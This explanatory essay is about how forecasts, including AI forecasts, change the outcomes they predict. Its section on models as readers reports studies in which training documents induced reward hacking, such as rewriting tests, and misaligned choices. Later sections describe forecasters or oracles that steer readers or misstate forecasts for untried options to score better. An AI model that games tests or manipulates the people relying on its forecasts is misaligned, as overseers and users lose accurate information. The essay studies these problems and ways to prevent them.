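AI forecasters also rely on prediction markets. Good Judgment notes that when researchers showed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 the market price, its forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with that price. It also describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and said of one forecast that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Dominus (2026) examined 527 ForecastBench entrants and found that by August, after allowing for the number of tests,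 none had clearly beaten the prices it was shown, and neither had the superforecasters.

An AI system that copies the market adds no new information, but it can spread the market's mistakes to more people. If it also trades, other people may take the unchanged price as a sign that somebody has checked it.

### Why good calibration doesn't rule out influence

A 2026 study in *PNAS* examined about one million settled questions from three prediction markets and Metaculus, covering twelve subjects and periods from hours to years. According to the abstract, quoted in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026), events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time, although there were systematic errors in some important areas. These were mostly collective human forecasts, but AI systems copy them.

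Calibration is a weak test even of accuracy. *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker, 2026) gives the example of a market that prices every team at 50% in a sport without draws. Every match has one winner and one loser, so the market is perfectly calibrated even though its prices contain no information about which team will win.

It is an even weaker test of influence, because the study compares forecasts with what happened after people had seen them. Suppose 20 of 100 companies would fail without a forecast. A market puts each company's chance of failure at 30%, nervous suppliers demand cash, and 30 companies fail. The market's forecasts are perfectly calibrated even though they caused ten of the failures.

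A well-run market could settle at such a fixed point without any trader working out the response function. If the price in this example were 25%, about 28 companies would fail, so anyone who noticed could profit by betting on failure until the price reached 30%.

The study does count against the possibility that prices regularly set off strong reactions that traders failed to foresee. If they did, events priced at 70% wouldn't happen 70% of the time, unless errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Some of the forecasts surely had no effect, since betting on New York's weather doesn't change it.

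To measure a market's influence on an event, researchers would need the price to move for reasons unrelated to that event. Decker found a candidate in traders' lucky wins. Traders who win one bet tend to put the money into other markets they already follow, so a lucky win brings new money to those markets for unrelated reasons. But the extra money didn't move prices, at least in the short run, so researchers can't use it to test whether a change in price would have changed events.

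### Véliz on prediction and power

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks people should worry less about whether predictions are accurate and more about who makes them. In her 2026 book *Prophecy*, she argues that forecasts about people are often a way of controlling them. She told Lawfare that predictions can be speech acts, the philosopher J. L. Austin's term for words that do something instead of describing it. Someone who announces that a technology is inevitable may have a financial stake in it, and the announcement encourages others to build the technology, buy it or give up opposing it.

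In *Prophecy*, a podcast about the book, Véliz and Green (2026) discuss a job applicant whom a hiring algorithm rates as unemployable. Most employers use much the same algorithm or the same data, so they all turn the applicant down. The company that sells the algorithm can then point out that the applicant never found a job, as predicted.

The mechanism is plausible, and it resembles the way patrols keep finding crime where the software sends them. But the example is hypothetical, and it depends on how similar employers' systems are. It also shows only that the person stayed unemployed, not whether they would have done the job well, which is what the algorithm was supposed to predict.

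Véliz also goes too far in maintaining that nobody knows the future. The preprint of the *PNAS* study, *The knowability of the future*, concludes that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". Forecasts' influence on outcomes can explain some of this predictability, but not successful forecasts of things that forecasts can't affect. The book also claims, according to the University of Oxford's *From Ancient Oracles to AI*, that predictions about people tend to be self-fulfilling. Teachers' expectations fit that claim, but the burglary forecasts in Los Angeles seem to have been self-defeating.

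De Neufville responds differently, arguing that cheap AI could make forecasting "a tool everyone can use". A tenants' group could then check a landlord's predictions, or a small charity could check a ministry's. This would weaken the advantage of those who can afford experts. But Véliz's worry would remain, because if everyone consults systems from a handful of companies, those companies keep control.

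### Two scenarios about AI

In his November essay, Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. He cites, for example, a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year. If these low forecasts slowed progress at all, they didn't slow it enough to come true.

More dramatic predictions have reached more readers. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander and three others published *AI 2027*, which describes AI companies automating their own research while the United States races China. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone. The following month, Vice President JD Vance told *The New York Times* he had read it.

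Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, but there is little sign that it changed policy. He had already argued against heavy regulation of AI in a speech in Paris in February 2025, before the scenario came out. The AI plan that the administration published that July, *Winning the Race*, continued this policy, so it is weak evidence that the scenario encouraged the race it warned about.

There is a stronger case that an essay by Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, had an effect. "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" is written as a memo from June 2028, after AI has replaced masses of office workers. As Lichtenberg (2026) summarises it, the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% and unemployment has reached 10.2%. Citrini called the essay a "scenario, not a prediction".

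The Citrini Research essay appeared on Sunday, 22 February 2026, and spread quickly among traders. On Monday the S&P 500 fell about 1% and the Dow Jones index 1.7%, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) reports that shares in many companies named in the essay fell sharply, and that the software firms Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each lost more than 9%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the dip might have been "partly caused" by a work of fiction.

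The market could have fallen 1% that day without the essay. Investors were trying to make sense of changes to American tariffs, and Oninvest's *A new wave of soft-apocalypse and fears over duties* (2026) attributes a 13% fall in IBM's shares to new features in an Anthropic programming tool. The timing doesn't fit perfectly either, since Sosnick (2026), in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*, noted that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat and briefly rose, although futures had fallen overnight. Fortune (2026) reported that fears about AI had already helped to push the index down 1.6% on 12 February, ten days before the essay.

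The essay probably lowered the value of some of the companies it named that day. Estimating by how much would require comparing them with similar companies it left out, and even that would be difficult because the essay presumably named the companies that looked most exposed to AI. Monday's fall also came nowhere near the 38% crash in the scenario, and share prices are weak evidence of whether office workers will lose their jobs.

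Critics replied within days, and the CHRO Association, a group for heads of personnel, collected several of their responses. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that if AI pushed wages down, prices would fall too, so people wouldn't necessarily be poorer. Another commentator, Rupak Ghose, asked whether a newsletter that can sink a whole sector is now a greater danger to markets than AI.

### When the reader is a model

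All the forecasts so far have worked by changing what people do. A prediction about AI can also take effect without anyone believing it, because AI companies train language models on web text. Some of that text predicts that AI will lie, seek power or resist being switched off. Models learn to continue text plausibly, so a model trained on text about AIs deceiving people may produce deceptive text when its prompt identifies it as an AI. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, called this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment in a 2025 essay.

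An earlier experiment showed that descriptions alone can change a model's behaviour. In *Taken out of context*, Lukas Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained models on text about invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German, but included no examples of Pangolin's answers. When the researchers later prompted a model to respond as Pangolin, it often answered in German if the training text had described the chatbot in many different wordings.

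Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic tested something closer to a forecast in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating, for example by rewriting the tests that check a program. The researchers trained models on two sets of invented documents, one claiming that Claude, Anthropic's model, often cheats in this way and the other that it almost never does. Neither set showed how to cheat. Models trained on the first set cheated more, and those trained on the second cheated less. Further training of the kind companies normally use removed the worst behaviour.

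Those experiments used extra documents to train models that had already learned from ordinary text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied how much of the training text described good and bad AI behaviour. They then gave the models situations where an AI could choose a safe or a misaligned action.

The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding training documents about misbehaving AI raised this to about half, while adding ones about well-behaved AI cut it to 9%. The differences shrank but didn't disappear after the later training that turns the models into assistants.

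Because the researchers controlled what each model read, this is much better evidence of cause than any comparison of existing models. But a model that picked between the two options at random would choose the misaligned one half the time, so the 45% may partly reflect a small model's confusion. Choosing an answer on a test is also different from acting badly when given real tools. And 6.9 billion parameters is small by 2026 standards, so the effect could be stronger or weaker in the largest models.

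The hopeful documents changed behaviour by 36 points, while the gloomy ones changed it by only a few. Adding more gloom may have made little difference because ordinary web text already contains plenty. If the pattern holds in larger models, writing about AI that behaves well would do more good than asking people to stop publishing warnings.

Keeping warnings out of the training data might also help, but it could leave a model knowing less about the dangers that researchers want it to help with. Keeping them from people would be worse, because a warning that AI will deceive its users may lead engineers to test for deception and fix it. The same warning may make a model slightly more deceptive if it goes into the training data, and the experiments measure only this effect.

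## Can forecasts be made that inform without steering?

Leaving warnings about AI out of a model's training data keeps them from influencing the model, but the model then knows less. Many governments ban polls shortly before an election, which similarly keeps polls from influencing voters but leaves voters less informed. Forecasters can instead publish a number that already allows for people's reactions, or give a separate forecast for each way people might respond. Researchers have also designed AI systems that would gain nothing by steering outcomes.

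Each of these remedies has a drawback. Conditional forecasts, which give the expected outcome under each possible response, are the most promising because they can be accurate and still help people decide. But they can fail if the forecast also affects the outcome through something other than the response, and AI systems seem to be worse at them than at ordinary forecasts.

### Keeping forecasts from voters

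Many countries ban the publication of polls shortly before elections. *Freedom to Publish Opinion Polls 2017*, a survey of 133 countries by the World Association for Public Opinion Research (WAPOR), found that 32% had no blackout before elections and a third had one lasting one to six days. Another 23% had blackouts of a week or more, according to Policy Options (2023). WAPOR's next survey, *Freedom to Publish Opinion Polls 2023*, covered 157 countries. Research Live (2023) reports that 46% of them limited the publication of pre-election polls and 15% allowed no election polling at all. CBS News notes, in an article about Greece's two-week ban, that the First Amendment rules out such laws in the United States.

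Exit polls face tighter rules. An older survey in the South China Morning Post article *most countries restrict poll data* found that 70% of the countries allowing exit polls let the media publish them only after voting closed. Timing matters most in India, where large elections run in phases. Chatterjee and Kamal (2019), in *Voting for the Underdog or Jumping on the Bandwagon*, explain that officials restricted exit polls there in 2009 because early results might sway people voting in later rounds.

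The best evidence for withholding results comes from the French overseas territories. Morton and colleagues estimated that knowing the mainland outcome had cut turnout there by about 11 points. France solved the problem by moving the territories' vote to the day before the mainland's, when there was no result to leak. A ban on publishing results or forecasts that already exist is harder to enforce. In 2017, Belgian and Swiss websites published French exit polls early, and voters can find forecasts on foreign betting markets even when local newspapers may not publish them.

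The case for banning ordinary polls is weaker, because they can also bring people out to vote. In *Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2023) used daily records of postal votes from Geneva to study Swiss referendums. Turnout rose sharply just after the release of a poll showing a closer race, with no difference in turnout beforehand. Suppose the last legal poll shows a ten-point lead and the race then narrows to two points. Under a ban, some people who would have voted in a close race will stay at home because they don't know the race has narrowed, though parties that can afford private polls will know.

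When Ontario's chief electoral officer proposed a two-week ban on publishing polls, Policy Options objected that there was no evidence it would lead to more enlightened votes. That objection seems right for ordinary polls. But holding back exit polls until everyone has voted deprives voters of much less information, since they can still read every earlier poll.

### Publishing a number that allows for the reaction

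A forecaster who publishes a fixed point, a forecast that is still correct after people react, doesn't have to withhold anything. But an accurate forecast of this kind can have more influence than an inaccurate one. In a simulation from Armstrong and O'Rourke's *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), a company's profit is 70% of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60% of the published forecast. For a company that would otherwise have earned 6, the response function is

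R(p) = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6p

Publishing a profit forecast of 6 raises the company's profit by 1.8, to 7.8, so the forecast is inaccurate. The fixed point, where the forecast equals the resulting profit, is 4.2/0.4, or 10.5. Publishing 10.5 is perfectly accurate, but it raises profit by 4.5, more than the inaccurate forecast does.

The forecaster also has to know the response function. If she thinks the slope is 0.5 when it is really 0.6, she will publish 8.4 and the company will earn 9.24.

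When there are several self-consistent forecasts, publishing the one closest to what would have happened anyway can still change who wins. In the invented electorate where a candidate would win with 52% of the vote without a poll, the self-consistent forecasts were 42%, 48% and 62%. The closest to 52% is 48%, so publishing it would make her lose. The only self-consistent forecast that would keep her the winner is 62%, which would give her a landslide.

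### A separate forecast for each response

In the distancing example from Boeken and colleagues, no single forecast can be correct, because officials prevent the outbreak whenever the forecast is above 50% and let it happen otherwise. Suppose the forecaster instead publishes two forecasts, a 100% chance of an outbreak without distancing and a 0% chance with it. Officials impose distancing and no outbreak occurs, as the second forecast implied. The first forecast is also correct, although it goes untested. The two forecasts strongly influence what officials do, but they don't change what distancing would achieve, so the forecaster doesn't have to adjust either number for the effect of publishing it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses the same format when it projects temperatures for several levels of emissions.

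A conditional forecast works if it affects the outcome only through the response named in its condition. Boeken and colleagues prove that if a forecaster knows only which things influence which, and not how, a correct conditional forecast is certain to exist only in this case. A real outbreak probably wouldn't meet this requirement. If people read that an outbreak is certain without distancing, many will stay at home before officials decide anything, as some did before Christmas in the Omicron wave. The forecaster would then have to include voluntary behaviour in the condition, for example by publishing the chance of an outbreak if contacts fall by 10%, 30% or 50%.

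Confounding, where something else affects both the response and the outcome, causes a different failure. Suppose officials in 100 regions decide whether to impose distancing partly based on the severity of the local wave.

| Wave | Regions | Regions with distancing | Chance that hospitals overflow with distancing | Chance without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50 | 40 | 50% | 80% |
| Mild | 50 | 10 | 10% | 20% |

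Distancing makes hospitals less likely to overflow, whether or not a region's wave is severe. But officials mostly impose it where the wave is severe, so hospitals overflow in 42% of regions with distancing and only 32% of those without. A forecaster could accurately publish those figures, but an official who took them as the effects of distancing would drop the policy. If every region did so, hospitals would overflow in half of them.

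In Alexander's political example, a bad economy may be more likely the year after the Democrats win an election, but perhaps only because a bad economy helped them win. People usually want to know the causal effect of a Democratic win if everything else stayed the same.

Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested to Alexander that an AI system could approach the causal question by adding the confounding factors to the condition. In the table, that would mean forecasting separately for severe and mild waves. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is too many to ask people about but manageable for an AI system. At least one company tries something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method can't correct for a factor that nobody thought to include.

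### Lying about the option nobody takes

Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, a forecaster scored on accuracy may do better by publishing a false one. Suppose a doctor will choose whichever of two treatments has the better forecast. Treatment A cures 50% of patients and treatment B cures 25%. If the forecaster is honest, the doctor chooses A, and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If she claims that A cures only 20%, the doctor chooses B, whose results are easier to predict, and the expected error falls to 0.19. Because no patient receives A, there are no results to show that her forecast for it was false.

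Boeken and colleagues, who adapt these figures from earlier work, prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this for every way people might respond to forecasts. One solution is to pay the forecaster according to how the patient does, plus a smaller bonus for accuracy. If a cure is worth 1 and the bonus is 0.2 × (1 − squared error), the forecaster earns 0.65 on average by being honest and 0.41 by lying. The bonus has to be too small to ever outweigh the difference between two treatments. This makes the forecaster an adviser with a stake in the result, and it requires somebody to put a value on every outcome, which is much harder for a lockdown than for a cure.

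Another solution is to compare the forecast with how often the event happens across many cases, so that the forecaster gains nothing from steering towards a predictable option. If half the patients on treatment A recover, a forecast of 50% receives no penalty, even though each recovery was hard to predict. But this requires repeated cases, and it doesn't penalise a false forecast for a treatment that no doctor tries. Doctors could sometimes choose a treatment at random to check the forecasts, but some patients would then get the worse one.

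### Making predictors compete

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) proposes a solution that doesn't require anyone to put a value on outcomes. Two or more AI predictors each forecast the result of every option. The person deciding takes the most favourable forecast for each option and picks the option that looks best. Once the result is known, each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores add up to zero.

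Under zero-sum scoring, a predictor gains nothing by steering towards an easier question, because the question becomes easier for its rival too. If both predictors claim that treatment A cures 20% of patients, the doctor chooses B and both score zero. If one of them switches to the true figure of 50%, the doctor chooses A. The honest predictor's expected squared error is then 0.25 and the other's is 0.34, so the honest one's expected score is 0.09. Each predictor can therefore gain by exposing the other's lie. Hudson proves that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes, options and predictors alike, only zero-sum ones can provide this guarantee, so developers would have to build in the competition deliberately.

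Hudson tested the idea in a small artificial world with eight options and eight outcomes, using training that deliberately rewarded models for influencing the user's choice. Models trained without competition became more accurate about whichever option the user chose. Their accuracy across all the options improved at first but then declined, and the user's results stopped improving. With competition, both the forecasts and the user's results kept improving. A second test used a model that had learned to steer. Competition between two slightly different predictions from that model removed the tendency faster than only removing the reward for steering.

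The proof assumes that all predictors have the same information, which competing companies' systems would not. Suppose two predictors both correctly estimate that treatment A cures 50% of patients, but for treatment B one has the correct estimate of 48% and the other estimates 38%. If both report their estimates, the doctor chooses A and both score zero. If the better-informed predictor instead reports 51% for B, the doctor chooses B, and that predictor scores about 0.009 because its forecast for B is much closer to the truth than its rival's. The harm is small because B is nearly as good as A, but the predictor has still gained by steering. Predictors built from one model would share more information, but also the model's mistakes, which competition between them can't expose.

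The options also have to be specific enough. Hudson imagines a professor choosing a restaurant for lunch. If the predictors forecast only how much the professor will enjoy each restaurant, a low forecast might lead the professor to order a cheap dish there, which could make the forecast come true. Listing every dish as a separate option prevents this but greatly increases the number of options. A search that keeps halving the list could find the best of 1,000 options in about ten comparisons, and Hudson describes a method that needs only one. Forecasts for the rejected options remain less reliable, because a predictor has little to lose from small errors about options nobody tries.

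### Answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke take a different approach for an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. They assume it is extremely intelligent and will manipulate its readers if that earns it a higher reward, so their "counterfactual oracle" is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer.

After the oracle answers a question, a random draw determines whether people see the answer. Usually the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people then read the answer. Occasionally the answer stays hidden, and an automatic scorer later compares it with the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Since a hidden answer can't influence anyone, the oracle gets the highest reward by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its forecast.

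Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way on 26 invented companies like the one above. Its error fell to zero when the forecasts were hidden. When people read the forecasts, profits were still 30% higher than predicted, and more training didn't help because the network learned only from hidden forecasts. If one forecast in 100 stays hidden, collecting 1,000 training examples takes about 100,000 forecasts.

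The design also requires people to go without the hidden answers, which would be hard to justify for hurricane warnings. When an answer is hidden, they can't ask a second oracle the same question, or the first oracle may predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. The scorer has to be safe from manipulation and able to check the outcome. To ask whether a treatment works, for example, doctors would have to test it even when they hadn't seen the oracle's answer.

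*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a system that always shows users its answers. It chooses the answer that would be most accurate in an internal model of the world where nobody reads its answers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that designs of this kind remove the incentive for self-fulfilling prophecies because nothing that happens in the real world after people read an answer affects the reward. But if people always read the answers, nobody can check the system's model of what would happen if they didn't. Its records may also include the effects of earlier forecasts.

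Training a forecasting system to ignore its influence doesn't remove that influence. Depositors who read that there is a 20% chance of a bank run may panic, however the system was trained. Such training addresses deliberate or accidental steering by the forecaster, but people can still react to a forecast in ways that make it wrong.

### How well do AI systems answer conditional questions?

AI systems have roughly matched superforecasters on ordinary questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. But Alexander reported in November 2026 that they did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier, apparently because they didn't fully understand the questions. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI systems were still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, and wouldn't guess how the systems compared with an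 average smart person.

Real events are a poor test because only one of the possible responses happens. The institute has therefore turned to simulations, which researchers can rerun from the same starting point. In a pilot reported in *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) used the strategy game *Freeciv*. They changed a civilisation's government or gave it 500 gold, then let the game continue. They describe this part of the work as a demonstration.

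The full study, by Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), also called *ForecastBench-Sim*, tested 24 models. The researchers paused eight games and replayed each one 1,000 times to measure how likely various events were. They then told the models one fact about the game's future and asked them to update their forecasts. When the fact made a real difference, models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often moved them by the wrong amount, so the updates didn't improve accuracy on average.

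The models' updated forecasts were typically off by about 34 percentage points. No model did better than a simple average from other games, which didn't use the new fact and was off by about 25 points. Someone who knew the true chances beforehand and ignored the new fact would have been off by only about 12 points, so much of the models' error must have come from modeling the game poorly to begin with. The results therefore don't show that conditional reasoning was the main problem.

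The models did better with a simulated epidemic. Given a description of an outbreak in a region of 5,000 people, they predicted how many more would be infected if 25%, 50% or 90% of residents received a vaccine. All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, with an average error score of about 0.7 against 2.86. The task was fairly easy because the models had information on how well the vaccine worked and didn't have to account for who decided on vaccination. Without a vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations.

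The researchers ran the models on their lowest reasoning settings where possible, so both tests may understate what the models can do. Neither simulation included people who reacted to the forecasts, so the tests can't show whether a model would account for the effects of its own forecasts.

Forecasting accuracy is also a poor guide to causal understanding in business data. Hong, Hwang and Shankar (2026), in *From Forecasting to World Modeling*, tested models (not chatbots) that forecast from tables and time series. How accurately a model forecast sales didn't indicate how well it predicted the effect of a price change. Giving the table-based models more context improved their sales forecasts but not their predictions of the effect of price. For example, a shop that raises its prices every December may also sell more that month, and a model can forecast those sales well while wrongly implying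 that higher prices attract customers.

### Warnings that are meant to steer

Some forecasts ought to change what happens. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want answers that prevent themselves from coming true. The Ebola and Covid projections were useful to the extent that they did this. A forecaster who tried to have no influence would be no help in an emergency.

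An accurate warning can still steer people. In the distancing example, both forecasts are correct, and together they persuade officials to act. But they also leave officials free to decide that distancing isn't worthwhile, which a single frightening number doesn't.

Someone still has to choose which outcome to aim for, and forecasters have no special claim to make that choice. A patient may prefer a shorter life without the side effects of treatment, but a forecaster rewarded for keeping patients alive longer would steer them towards treatment. Central banks have a legal duty to influence inflation, and public health agencies have one to prevent disease. Both answer to elected governments. A pollster has no such authority over who wins an election, and a company that sells AI forecasts has no such authority either.

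Forecasters who leave the decision to officials can still steer it by omitting some of the options. If modellers publish only the deaths expected from a full lockdown and from doing nothing, they make lockdown look like the only alternative to disaster. Officials and the public should be able to ask for forecasts of other options, including ones the modellers think unwise.
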